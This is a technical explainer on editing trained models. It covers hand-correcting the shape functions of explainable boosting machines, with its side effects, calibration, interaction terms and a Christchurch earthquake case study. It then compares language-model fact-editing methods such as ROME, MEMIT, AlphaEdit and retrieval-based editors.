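| Make a whole curve monotone | `monotonize` |

These functions change the model they are applied to, so it makes sense to call `copy` first and keep the original for comparison.

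Overwriting entries by hand requires finding the right ones in `term_scores_`, which holds one table per term. `bins_` lists the boundaries between bins. Entry 0 in a table is always the score for missing values, so the first real bin is entry 1. In InterpretML's example, the boundaries are 7.5 and 8.5, and a value of exactly 7.5 goes into the bin above that boundary, which is entry 2.

`monotonize` works on a whole curve, unlike GAM Changer's version. It would flatten much of one side of the U-shaped breathing-rate curve. To make only part of a curve monotone, a programmer can run isotonic regression, which scikit-learn includes, on the bins in that part, weighted by their counts, and write the results back into the table. One contributor to the discussion Garve started suggested splitting a single-peaked curve at its highest bin and making each side monotone separately. The same approach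 works for a U-shaped curve split at its lowest bin.

By default, `monotonize` also sets the direction based on whether the learned scores tend to rise or fall. This is risky when the learned direction is wrong. If a treatment effect makes a curve fall where it should rise, the default will make it fall consistently. The editor should state the direction, as in InterpretML's example with age and income.

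Deleting a whole term changes every patient's score, not just the scores of patients in the bar being corrected. If 10% of patients have asthma, with a score of −0.4, the others have a score of about +0.04, because the term averages zero. Scaling the term to zero with `scale` removes that 0.04 and leaves the model's constant and the average score unchanged. Setting only the asthma bar to zero keeps the other patients' scores the same and raises the average by 0.04. An editor could cancel that rise by lowering the constant, but this would lower everyone's predicted risk just to keep the old average. If the asthma score was wrong because of a treatment effect, the average for untreated patients should be higher, so the constant is better left as it is.

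Moving a model between GAM Changer and newer versions of InterpretML can cause errors. Ecosyste.ms' *interpretml/gam-changer issues and pull requests* lists an open report that GAM Changer fails to read models containing curves already made monotone. HenrikSmith (2024) reported in *Question* that edits to the scores alone worked, but changing the number of bins caused errors. GAM Changer had updated the scores but not the matching list of bin weights, so InterpretML could no longer explain the model or make predictions with it.

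### Whether the error bars still mean anything

InterpretML draws error bars on its curves. It trains several versions of the model (16 by default in its regression model) on different subsets of the data, averages their scores to get the final curve, and uses their standard deviation in each bin as the error bar. A short bar means that the versions gave similar scores, but the score can still be wrong because they can all learn the same treatment effect.

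After an edit, the error bar no longer describes the score it is attached to. If versions of the model gave asthma a score of about −0.4 and a physician changes it to +0.2, the spread among those versions doesn't measure how sure the physician is of +0.2. Paul Koch, who helps maintain InterpretML, told HenrikSmith that error bars no longer represent the graphs fairly once someone has modified them, and that deleting the bars would probably make sense. InterpretML's *Custom Interactions*, an example in which the developers combine several models by hand, also removes them.

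GAM Changer sets the error bars of edited curves to zero, as HenrikSmith found in *Question*. Scaling a term to zero in InterpretML has the same effect. A reader who doesn't know about the edit could mistake a zero-length bar for complete certainty, so removing the bar and marking the bin as edited is safer. The bars on untouched curves still describe the original training, and an editor who wants to keep them can plot them from the saved copy.

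Editing only the final curve can make two of InterpretML's prediction functions disagree. InterpretML stores the final curve in `term_scores_` and the scores of the separate versions in `bagged_scores_`. The ordinary prediction function uses the final curve, but according to InterpretML's documentation, `predict_with_uncertainty` averages the separate versions. If an editor overwrites only `term_scores_`, the ordinary function should therefore return the corrected risk for a patient with asthma, while `predict_with_uncertainty` should return the old one. Making the same change in every version would make the two predictions agree again, but the uncertainty reported for that patient would then leave out any doubt about the new asthma score.

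## Checking an additive-model edit for side effects

An additive model only adds up its terms, so an editor can work out exactly what an edit will do to the score before applying it. If the editor changes input j's score in bin k by δₖ and touches nothing else, then

new score = old score + δₖ, for cases in bin k

new score = old score, for cases outside the edited bins

The change in probability depends on the case's other inputs, but a shift of δ in the score can change the probability by at most tanh(δ/4). This maximum occurs when the score moves from −δ/2 to δ/2. Raising the asthma bar by 0.4 therefore can't raise anyone's predicted risk by more than 10 percentage points.

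This guarantee covers scores, but decisions can still change for people whose scores stay the same. Suppose a hospital has ten free intensive-care beds and gives them to the ten patients with the highest predicted risk. If the edit moves an asthmatic patient into the top ten, someone else loses a bed, possibly a patient without asthma. With a fixed cut-off, such as admitting everyone above 15%, the edit can't change the decision for anyone whose score stays the same.

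### Calibration and subgroups

A model is calibrated if about 10% of the cases it gives a 10% risk go on to have the outcome. Training pulls the average prediction in each bin with many cases towards the rate in the records, so almost any edit makes the model less well calibrated on those records. Suppose 1,000 asthmatic patients each have a predicted risk of 10%, and 100 of them died. Adding 0.4 to their scores raises each risk to 14.2%, so the model now predicts 142 deaths, 42 more than occurred. If the edit is meant to correct for a treatment effect, the editor wants this gap, because it estimates how many more patients would have died without the special care. If the editor only meant to smooth out a random bump, the gap would suggest that the bump was real.

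Editing a bin changes the predictions for everyone in it, so an edit can disproportionately affect a group that is overrepresented there, as women were among the oldest pneumonia patients. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, measured something similar by leaving an input out of an EBM. On census records of 32,561 people, leaving out sex raised the error in predicting a high income by 2.3% overall, but by 5.8% for women and 1.5% for men. On the records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, leaving out race raised the error in predicting reoffending by 0.1% overall and by 6% for Asian defendants. There were only 31 Asian defendants, so that figure could easily be chance. The figure for women is based on 10,771 people and is much more reliable.

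### Effects stored in interaction terms

The curve an expert edits may show only part of an input's effect. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) showed in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* that one can move values between shape functions and interaction terms without changing any prediction. They write one function of two yes/no inputs in four ways that seem to give contradictory accounts of what each input does.

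This matters a great deal for editing. Take an invented model that lowers the score of asthmatic patients aged 65 or over by 0.6 and leaves everyone else at zero, and assume that the four combinations of age and asthma are equally common. One version of the model stores the whole −0.6 in the grid for age and asthma, with both curves flat. Another version spreads it over the terms:

- a constant of −0.15
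- an asthma term of −0.15 with asthma and +0.15 without
- an age term of −0.15 from 65 and +0.15 below
- a grid of −0.15 for older asthmatics and younger non-asthmatics, and +0.15 for the other two groups

The two versions give every patient the same score. The table shows what happens when an editor deletes only the asthma term, or both the asthma term and the grid.

| Patients | Before | Grid version, asthma term deleted | Spread version, asthma term deleted | Grid version, both deleted | Spread version, both deleted |
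|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65, no asthma | 0 | 0 | −0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Under 65, asthma | 0 | 0 | +0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 65 or over, no asthma | 0 | 0 | −0.15 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 65 or over, asthma | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.45 | 0 | −0.3 |

In the grid version, deleting the asthma term does nothing, and an expert looking only at the curves would not have found the fault. In the spread version, deleting both terms leaves some of the asthma effect in the age curve, so older patients without asthma now look safer than they are.

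A better method is to calculate each record's score with and without asthma and take the difference. This difference depends only on the predictions, so it is −0.6 for older patients and 0 for younger ones in both versions. The editor can then add 0.6 to the grid cell for older asthmatics, which removes the fault from either version without changing anyone else's score.

Lengerich and colleagues call the spread version purified, meaning that every row and column of the grid averages zero. Their algorithm subtracts each row's average from that row and adds it to the matching curve. It then does the same for the columns, and repeats both steps until every average is zero. Each round at least halves what is left to move, and in their tests the first round moved nearly everything. Centring each term, as EBMs do, would not purify the grid version. It would change the four cells to 0.15, 0.15,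 0.15 and −0.45, and the asthma bars would stay flat.

The purified curves also depend on how many cases each cell holds. If only one in five asthmatics were 65 or over, the first step would move −0.12 into the asthma bar instead of −0.3. Lengerich and colleagues found that this choice of weights noticeably changed the strength of the curves in a model of reoffending. In a model of Californian house prices, the unpurified grid for latitude and longitude put the most expensive homes in the Pacific Ocean, an error that purification removed. EBMs are less prone to the problem because the program fits the curves before the interaction terms. In an EBM-type model of deaths in intensive care, purification barely changed the age curve but clearly changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function that appeared in many interaction terms. An editor should be most careful with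 such inputs.

Editors sometimes leave an interaction term unchanged on purpose. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) describes an EBM that detects in satellite images overshooting tops, the domes that strong updraughts push through the top of a thunderstorm. Its brightness curve gave high scores to some dark pixels that turned out to be low clouds and other dark areas, so the researchers flattened that part of the curve. They kept an interaction term that still raises the score of dark, cold pixels, because it helps find tops in shadow. Someone who read only the edited curve would wrongly conclude that darkness never raises the score.

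### Effects stored in other curves

Purification doesn't help when the rest of a pattern sits in the curve of a correlated input, such as the inhaler prescription in the earlier example. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, give the general form of the problem. If some function hᵢ of input i is nearly equal to a function hⱼ of input j, then for any number Δ

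fᵢ(xᵢ) + fⱼ(xⱼ) ≈ [fᵢ(xᵢ) + Δhᵢ(xᵢ)] + [fⱼ(xⱼ) − Δhⱼ(xⱼ)]

The data can't determine Δ, so they can't determine the two curves either. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023) calls this concurvity. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the outcome depended directly on an input that was roughly the square of another. A model that used the other input instead had an error of 0.539, compared with 0.528 for the model with the right inputs. Because of random noise, the lowest possible error was about 0.5.

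Different training programs therefore produce different curves from the same records. Chang and colleagues compared several kinds of additive model on the Florida data. A version of the EBM that concentrates on the few strongest inputs showed no effect of race on reoffending, while a model made of smooth curves showed a strong one, though their AUCs were nearly equal (0.745 and 0.743). AUCs were also close on the pneumonia records, where four kinds of model scored between 0.850 and 0.853. The curves can vary even within a single kind of model. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) plots 100 sets of curves for a dataset of intensive-care patients, all drawn from models almost as good as the best one. Many follow the same trend, but some don't.

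Training a second kind of additive model before editing is worthwhile because a bump that appears in only one model may come from the program that fitted it. When Chang and colleagues generated outcomes from smooth curves, EBMs still found a sudden jump in risk at a blood pressure of 225. However, a bump that appears in both models can still be a treatment effect.

### An earthquake model edited by engineers

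Hsiao and colleagues edited curves and interaction terms together and report the results in unusual detail. Their EBM predicts lateral spreading, in which an earthquake liquefies wet soil and the ground slides sideways. The data cover 7,291 sites in Christchurch, New Zealand, after the 2011 earthquake. Aerial and satellite images showed that the ground had moved at least about 0.3 metres at 3,055 of the sites (42%). The model has five inputs (groundwater depth, strength of shaking, distance to the nearest river, elevation and slope) and an interaction term for each of the ten pairs of inputs.

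Engineers expect more spreading where groundwater is shallow, shaking is strong and a river is close. The model's scores only partly matched this expectation. It gave a negative score to groundwater less than 0.7 metres deep. Its score for shaking peaked at about 0.46 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and became strongly negative above 0.51 g. The grid for these two inputs subtracted a further 0.7 where shaking was above 0.51 g and groundwater was less than 1.2 metres deep.

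The researchers replaced the curves for groundwater and shaking with monotone S-shaped ones that level off at both ends:

f(x) = c / (1 + e^(−a(x − b))) + d

They read the original curve at 100 evenly spaced points, discarded those that contradicted their expectations, and fitted a, b, c and d to the rest. For groundwater, they excluded depths below 0.7 metres and from 1.0 to 1.5 metres. An S-shaped curve fitted the river distances badly. The original score peaked at 1.61 about 100 metres from the river, then dropped sharply to 0.5, so they drew a step by hand. They left elevation and slope unchanged because elevation has no clear physical meaning here and slope had little influence.

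Next they rebuilt the three 30 × 30 grids that combine the edited inputs. For each cell they added the values of the two new curves, then rescaled the sums to match the old grid's minimum and maximum. They replaced an old value only if it differed from the new one by more than 40% of the old grid's range. In the grid for groundwater and shaking, this changed about 12% of the cells. They also tried measuring the difference relative to the old value, but that mostly picked out cells with values close to zero and missed the faulty region.

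A sum of two curves contains no interaction, so the replaced cells add the effects of groundwater, shaking and distance a second time, when the edited curves already include them. Setting those cells to zero would have avoided this. The 40% threshold can also leave large errors in place. At one site, the edit changed the score from the grid for distance and shaking from −3.7 to +3.2. Both values lie within the old grid's range, so that range is at least 6.9 and the threshold, at 40% of it, is at least 2.8. A cell could therefore be wrong by 2.8 points, enough to multiply the odds by about 16, and still not be replaced.

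Replacing whole curves also loses most of the benefit of local edits, because it can change the score at nearly every site. Results on the test sites were worse by most measures.

| On the test sites | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Precision (share of predicted cases that spread) | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Recall (share of actual cases that the model found) | 0.70 | 0.71 |
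| False alarms, as a share of all sites | 6.9% | 12.2% |
| Missed cases, as a share of all sites | 13.2% | 12.8% |

The edit corrected the prediction at 56 test sites and made it wrong at 109, where it produced 78 new false alarms. Where the original and edited models disagreed, the edited one was right about a third of the time.

### Is physical consistency worth the loss?

Hsiao and colleagues consider the loss acceptable because the edited model's explanations now agree with physics. Their example is the site where the grid score changed from −3.7 to +3.2. It lies 90 metres from the river and shook strongly, but the ground did not spread. Only the original model predicted this correctly. They argue that it was right for the wrong reason, and that something missing from the data, such as the type of soil, probably protected the site.

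That defence is reasonable about the direction of the effect, since stronger shaking does not protect the ground. But it supports using the edited model only if that model predicts better in another earthquake or another city. The test sites come from the same city and earthquake as the training sites, so they can't show whether it does.

The evidence for a missing soil input is mixed. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2024), in *Explainable AI models for predicting liquefaction-induced lateral spreading*, added four measures of soil strength and type to an XGBoost model of the same earthquake. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.8%, and the odd shaking pattern remained. Hsiao, Rathje and Kumar (2025), in *Investigating the Effect of CPT in Lateral Spreading Prediction Using Explainable AI*, used a neural network to condense detailed soil profiles into 20 numbers. Accuracy rose from 79% to 83%, or about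 20 more correct predictions among some 500 test sites. Soil probably matters, but a gain in overall accuracy doesn't show that it explains the shaking pattern.

The 2024 study also found a simpler explanation for part of that pattern. Many of the most strongly shaken sites were on higher ground, far from the river. Among sites with shaking between 0.47 and 0.50 g, 84% of those above 4 metres did not move, compared with 42% of those lower down. The shaking curve probably included some of the effect of location. If so, forcing it to rise removes that information from the model without adding it to the elevation curve, and one would expect false alarms.

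Some of the records may also be wrong. In one area with shaking of 0.43 to 0.47 g, 77% of the sites appeared from the images to have spread, but surveyors on the ground had recorded only minor liquefaction and no apparent sideways movement. Part of the measured loss could therefore come from correct predictions that were counted as errors because the records were wrong.

Agreement with engineering knowledge doesn't guarantee good predictions either. *Evaluation of the Lateral Displacement Index Framework for Regional-scale Liquefaction Hazard Assessment* tested a widely used engineering method on 1,683 soil soundings from Christchurch. The method gave acceptable estimates of the movement in only 27% of cases, and its rate of false positives was 45%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the EBM's because the method predicts how far the ground moves, not just whether it spreads. However,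 the edited EBM also errs towards false alarms.

Which model is better probably depends on where people use it. Soil changes little between earthquakes, so if shallow groundwater in parts of Christchurch happens to coincide with clay, which resists liquefying, the original groundwater curve would still be useful there but could give wrong predictions in another city. The original shaking curve is harder to defend, because the next earthquake will shake different places most strongly. The researchers had good reasons to distrust both curves, but so far they haven't shown that their replacements predict better anywhere.

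### Two sites out of 21

The groundwater curve also offers a small check that an editor can do by hand. Only 21 training sites had groundwater less than 0.7 metres deep, and 2 of them spread. At the overall rate of 41.9%, one would expect about 9. If the sites were independent, the chance of seeing 2 or fewer would be

P = 0.581²¹ + 21 × 0.419 × 0.581²⁰ + 210 × 0.419² × 0.581¹⁹ ≈ 0.0014

or about once in 700 times. So the dip is unlikely to be ordinary noise, and a missing input becomes more plausible. The difference matters for the repair, because raising the scores of sites that really are safer creates false alarms.

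Hsiao and colleagues mention a second sparse region, with shaking above 0.51 g and groundwater less than 1.2 metres deep, where 2 of 35 sites spread. The same calculation gives a probability of about 1 in 500,000. The two regions may share many of the same sites, so the second result isn't separate evidence.

Both figures overstate the evidence because neighbouring sites are not independent. They tend to have the same soil, similar groundwater and nearly the same shaking, and the ground beneath them may move as one piece. If the 21 sites behaved as five independent patches of ground, the chance that none of the patches would spread is 0.581⁵, or about 1 in 15, which is not very unusual.

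The researchers also looked at this region because its curve was odd. Someone who inspects 50 regions has about a 7% chance of finding at least one that looks like a one-in-700 event, even if all the differences are random. The 42% may also be the wrong comparison if the shallow sites differ in other ways, such as their distance from the river. A better test would compare them with sites that are similar in the other inputs and treat each neighbourhood as one unit. The 2 in 21 is a good reason to look for a missing input, but it doesn't prove there is one.

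### Measuring the edited region

For an edit that changes only a few bins,

change in overall accuracy = share of cases edited × change in accuracy among them

An edit to 1% of cases can't lower overall accuracy by more than one percentage point, even if it makes every one of those predictions wrong, so overall accuracy can hide serious harm to those cases. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem in GAM Changer by letting users check performance on smaller groups of cases. The earthquake edit was easy to judge from overall figures only because it changed predictions for so many sites.

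Even within the edited region, each of the following measures has a blind spot, so it makes sense to use several of them.

| Measure, before and after the edit | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that became right or wrong | New false alarms and missed cases | Changes that don't cross the cut-off |
| Average predicted risk against the observed rate | Predictions that are too high or too low overall | Errors in opposite directions that cancel out |
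| Brier score | Any change in the error of the probabilities | Who bears the error |
| AUC | Changes in the order of cases | An equal shift in every score |
| Score of the same record with the input changed | Patterns left in interaction terms | Patterns left in correlated inputs |

If an editor adds 0.4 to the score of every asthmatic patient, their ranking relative to each other stays the same, so the AUC among asthmatics can't change.

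The editor should repeat the first three measures for subgroups within the region and give the number of cases each time, because finding no new errors in a small subgroup means little. If an edit causes no new errors among 28 patients, the true rate of new errors could still be as high as 10%. For the 21 shallow-groundwater sites, the usual 95% range for the true rate of spreading is about 1% to 30%, and it would be wider if the calculation allowed for similarity between neighbouring sites.

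It also helps to separate the effect of an edit from that of a lower cut-off. In the storm study, the edited model found 14.4% of the pixels labelled as storm activity, up from 7.0%, while its precision fell only from 0.519 to 0.487. But it also flagged more than twice as many pixels, and the original model would have found more of the labelled pixels too with a lower cut-off. A fairer comparison would set both models to flag the same number of pixels, though it would still be rough because the labels marked storm activity in general and not overshooting tops. A changed cut-off can't explain the 0.08 fall in AUC after the earthquake edit, because AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off.

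An edit should be checked on records that the editor did not use to choose it. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* reports that edits tuned too closely to particular images made the model worse, so people can overfit by hand too. The researchers recommend making a first round of edits on the training data before looking at the validation data. They also took the training, validation and test images from different years, because images from the same storm resemble each other. The equivalent for the earthquake model would be to hold out whole neighbourhoods or, better, another earthquake. Some of the original model's lead may come from having learned what happened next door to each test site, and a split by neighbourhood would show how much.

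## Editing a fact in a language model's weights

An additive model keeps its scores in tables, so an editor can find the entry for asthma, overwrite it and work out which patients the change affects. A language model has no such entry for a fact like the location of the Space Needle, but researchers have found ways to change such facts directly, often within seconds. Most of their methods alter the feed-forward layers, which they treat as the model's store of facts.

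### Keys and values

In a feed-forward layer, the matrix W_in determines which hidden units switch on, and W_out turns their activations into the layer's output. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) called a hidden unit's row in W_in its key and its column in W_out its value. They sampled 160 of the 65,536 units in a 16-layer model, collected the 25 text fragments that activated each unit most strongly, and asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for each of the 160 units. For example, one unit responded to text about television shows, and another to fragments ending in "substitutes".

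But an editor can't correct a fact just by finding its unit. A typical text fragment switched on between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 units in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the word ranked highest in the layer's output was not the top word of any single unit.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, instead treat all the hidden units together. The key k is the full list of hidden-unit values for one token, and the value is v = Wk, where W is short for W_out. In a layer with vectors of 4,096 numbers and 16,384 hidden units, k has 16,384 numbers and v has 4,096. "Space Needle" produces one key and "Louvre" another, and the same W turns each into its value. To change a fact, the editor has to change W so that one key gets a new value.

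### ROME step by step

Meng and colleagues call their method ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing. An edit might, for example, make a model place the Space Needle in Paris. Researchers often test editing methods with false facts like this one because the model is unlikely to give the new answer before the edit.

ROME's developers used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. They ran a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" through the model, then ran it again with random noise added to the subject's name, which made the right answer less likely. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored some of the model's internal values from the first run. If the right answer became more likely again, those values carried information about the fact. On 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%.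 Restoring the feed-forward outputs of about ten middle layers at the last token of the subject's name recovered 6.6 percentage points, while restoring attention outputs at the same token recovered 1.6. The developers chose layer 18 of 48, near the centre of the effect.

To compute the subject's key, k\*, the program feeds the model at least 20 short random texts that end in "Space Needle", records the hidden-unit values at the last token of each, and averages them. Averaging makes the edit less dependent on the words before the name.

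The program searches for the new value, *v\**, a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when substituted for the layer's output at that token. It starts from a guess and improves it in up to 20 small steps, without changing any weights. The search also penalises changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a tower.

*Change the matrix.* The new matrix is

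W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Wk* is the value the layer currently gives for the Space Needle, so v* − Wk* is the change it needs. The symbol ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. C is a square matrix, the sum of kkᵀ over 100,000 keys that the researchers collected by running Wikipedia articles through the model. It summarises which keys are common, and C⁻¹ is its inverse. The denominator is a single number. Multiplying W′ by k* cancels the fraction and gives exactly v*.

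The formula comes from a least-squares problem. Many matrices would give v* for k*, and ROME picks the one that changes the values of the sampled keys least. If K holds those keys as columns, so that C = KKᵀ, and Δ is the change to W, the problem is to

minimise ‖ΔK‖², subject to Δk* = v* − Wk*

The solution must satisfy ΔC = Λk*ᵀ for some column vector Λ, so Δ = Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ. The condition on k* then gives Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

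The whole edit takes about two seconds for GPT-2 XL. It is called "rank-one" because the change is a column multiplied by a row. For a 4,096 by 16,384 matrix, the column and row contain 20,480 numbers in total, but their product generally changes all 67 million weights.

### How much of the change other facts receive

Any other key k passes through the same altered matrix. Subtracting its old value from its new one gives

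W′k − Wk = (v* − Wk*) × (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The fraction on the right is the share of the change that k receives. For k*, it is 1. Suppose each key has only two numbers, with k* = (1, 0) and k = (0.6, 0.8), and C is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The fraction is then (1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8) / 1 = 0.6. If k is the key for the Louvre, the Louvre's value receives 60% of the change made to the Space Needle's value.

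An edit to a shape function doesn't spill over in this way. One can also describe its table of scores as a store, in which a patient's key has a 1 for the patient's own bin and a 0 for every other bin. Keys for different bins don't overlap, so the same formula gives a fraction of exactly zero. In a language model, a layer with 16,384 hidden units can hold at most 16,384 keys that don't overlap, but every token of every text produces a key, so some keys must overlap.

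An edit is likely to cause the most unintended changes in the model's answers about similar subjects. Meng and colleagues expected that editing the model's location for the Eiffel Tower would affect its answers about places such as the Louvre, so their test set, CounterFact, includes ten questions about similar subjects for each edit.

An edit is even more likely to alter other facts about the same subject. The model processes text from left to right, so when it reaches the end of "Space Needle" in "The Space Needle is in the city of", it hasn't yet processed the words that follow. A sentence about the tower's height that begins the same way therefore produces the same key, and the edit changes its value by the full amount. Reworded questions about the location also get the new value, as intended, but the edit can damage what the model writes about the subject in other contexts. After ROME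 had changed the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2* to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL wrote in one sample that Microsoft had used the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. The penalty in the search for v* reduces such errors but doesn't rule them out.

A sentence that gives the fact in reverse order, such as "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", doesn't name the subject before the answer, so Meng and colleagues need a second edit to change how the model completes it.

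The fraction measures the change in one layer's output, but the effect on the final answer may be larger or smaller. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* that even a small change can be large relative to the model's normal variation. In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the hidden vectors vary more than 100 million times as much in their strongest direction as in their weakest. A change that would be negligible in the strongest direction is therefore far larger than normal variation in the weakest. This would explain some damage from edits, though they don't assume that the weak directions carry any meaning, and a distortion there could be harmless.

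### Editing many facts

Using ROME for one fact after another lets each edit disturb the earlier ones. With C as the identity, a second edit at the key (0.6, 0.8) would alter the first fact's value by 0.6 of the second change. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which calculates thousands of edits together:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the keys of the new facts, and the columns of R are the changes needed in their values. C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over sampled text, multiplied by a number, typically 15,000. A higher number protects existing keys better but makes the edits less complete. ROME gives the edited key exactly the requested value, whereas MEMIT computes the best compromise between all the new values and all the old ones.

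For a single fact in a single layer, this compromise weakens the edit and the spill by the same proportion. With C₀ as the identity, the key (1, 0) gets 0.5 of the intended change and (0.6, 0.8) gets 0.3, so the ratio is still 0.6. The compromise helps when many facts are edited together, because the calculation accounts for their overlaps.

MEMIT also spreads the edit across several layers to keep the change to each matrix small. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, it edits layers 3 to 8. It first computes what the vector should be after layer 8. It then changes layer 3 to make up a sixth of the difference between the current vector and that target, runs the model again, changes layer 4 to make up a fifth of the remaining difference, and continues until layer 8 makes up the rest.

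Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, aim to prevent edits from changing the values of other stored keys at all. They collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and find directions along which these keys have almost no component. They use those directions to build a matrix P for which PK₀ = 0. The method restricts every weight change to the form ΔP. Since ΔPK₀ = 0 for any Δ, the sampled keys keep their old values. The method also penalises changes to facts that the user edited earlier.

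In the two-number example, suppose (0.6, 0.8) is the only key to protect. The only direction that doesn't overlap with it is (0.8, −0.6). If we leave out a term that AlphaEdit uses to limit the size of the change, the update gives a key (a, b) the share a − 0.75b, so the protected key gets 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. The table compares this with the other methods and adds a third, unprotected key.

| Share of the change | Edited key (1, 0) | Similar key (0.6, 0.8) | Third key (0, 1) |
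|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, C = identity | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| ROME, similar key added nine times to the sample behind C | 1 | 0.09 | −0.64 |
| MEMIT, one fact, C₀ = identity | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit, similar key protected | 1 | 0 | −0.75 |

Protecting the similar key shifts the unwanted change to the third key, which now changes by a large amount in the opposite direction. Real keys have thousands of numbers, so a program has much more room to avoid this. Still, the guarantee covers only the sampled keys and combinations of them, and the edit may disturb a fact that the sample misses more than ROME would.

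Even for the sampled keys, the guarantee is approximate. With 100,000 keys and far fewer hidden units, there is probably no direction that the keys never use. Fang and colleagues therefore count a direction as unused if its eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the keys use it, is no more than 0.01. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) points out that the program computes P once, from a fixed sample, so the guarantee doesn't establish what happens after many rounds of editing. In the study's tests, AlphaEdit was stable up to 3,000 edits and deteriorated after about 5,000. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) suggests that storing edits in little-used directions may also make them easier to lose, because later fine-tuning can overwrite those directions without penalty.

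Much of the recent work concerns edits that arrive one at a time. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit share one objective, a weighted sum of the error on new facts and the error on old ones. ROME is the extreme that gives all the weight to new facts, AlphaEdit is the extreme that gives it all to old ones, and MEMIT lies in between. The paper also derives an update that keeps a running sum of kkᵀ for the edited keys. After every new fact, this update gives the same matrix as a single MEMIT-style calculation for all the facts so far. Under the paper's assumptions, the worst-case size of the weights doesn't grow with the number of edits with this update. It grows linearly for methods that ignore earlier edits and logarithmically for methods that penalise changes to them. Rounding errors can still build up in practice.

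Other recent methods clean up each change after calculating it, for instance by setting its smallest entries to zero. The method in *LOKI* (2026) confines edits to little-used directions, as AlphaEdit does, and needs no external memory or extra parameters.

### Learned editors and separate memories

MEND, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2021, replaces the explicit formula with a second, smaller network. Ordinary fine-tuning calculates a gradient, which shows how to adjust each weight to make the right answer more likely. MEND's network transforms the gradient for the new fact into a weight change. According to Meng and colleagues' comparison with ROME, such editors need hours or days of training but then make an edit in about a tenth of a second.

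Like ROME, MEND builds its changes by multiplying columns by rows, so an edit still alters the layer's output for other keys. The size of this effect depends on what the editing network learned from its practice edits. An editor trained on one kind of fact may therefore affect other keys more when it edits another kind.

Other methods leave the original weights unchanged and keep the edits in a separate memory. SERAC sends questions about edited facts through a different set of parameters. GRACE stores changes to one layer's output under keys and applies each change only when a new input is close enough to its key. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) describes WISE as having a main memory for what the model learned in training and a side memory for edits.

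*Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) introduces LightEdit, which stores each edit as text. When a user asks a question, a search program retrieves the most similar edits and a small language model estimates how relevant each one is. LightEdit adds edits that score above 50% to the prompt with the question. It also lowers the probability of the first token of the old answer, because the model may otherwise repeat what it learned in training. If no edit scores above 50%, the unedited model answers.

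For those questions the spill is zero, as it is outside the edited bins of a shape function. The risk is instead that the relevance test makes a mistake. If it wrongly links a question about the Louvre to the Space Needle edit, the answer may change. If it misses a rephrased question about the Space Needle, the user gets the old answer. These errors are easier to investigate than spill in a weight matrix, because someone can read the stored edits, see which ones the program selected, and delete a bad one. But the system must search the edits for every question, and anyone who copies only the model's weights doesn't get the corrections. Ren and colleagues found that even a simple retrieval system did better than all the weight-editing methods they tested.

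### Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

ROME's developers took the success of their edits as evidence that they had found where the model stores facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, used causal tracing to locate each one, and edited each one at nine layers. If tracing is a good guide, an edit should work best in the layers where tracing finds the fact.

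The tracing result barely helped predict how successful ROME's edits would be. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in their success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect there.

The researchers found that ROME's average success score was above 96% at every layer they tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But that can't be the only reason tracing explained so little. They also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, where the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2%.

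Their hypothesis is that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Each layer adds its output to the same running vector, so a strong enough change in one layer can override what several others contribute. Their tests covered only short English statements of fact and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

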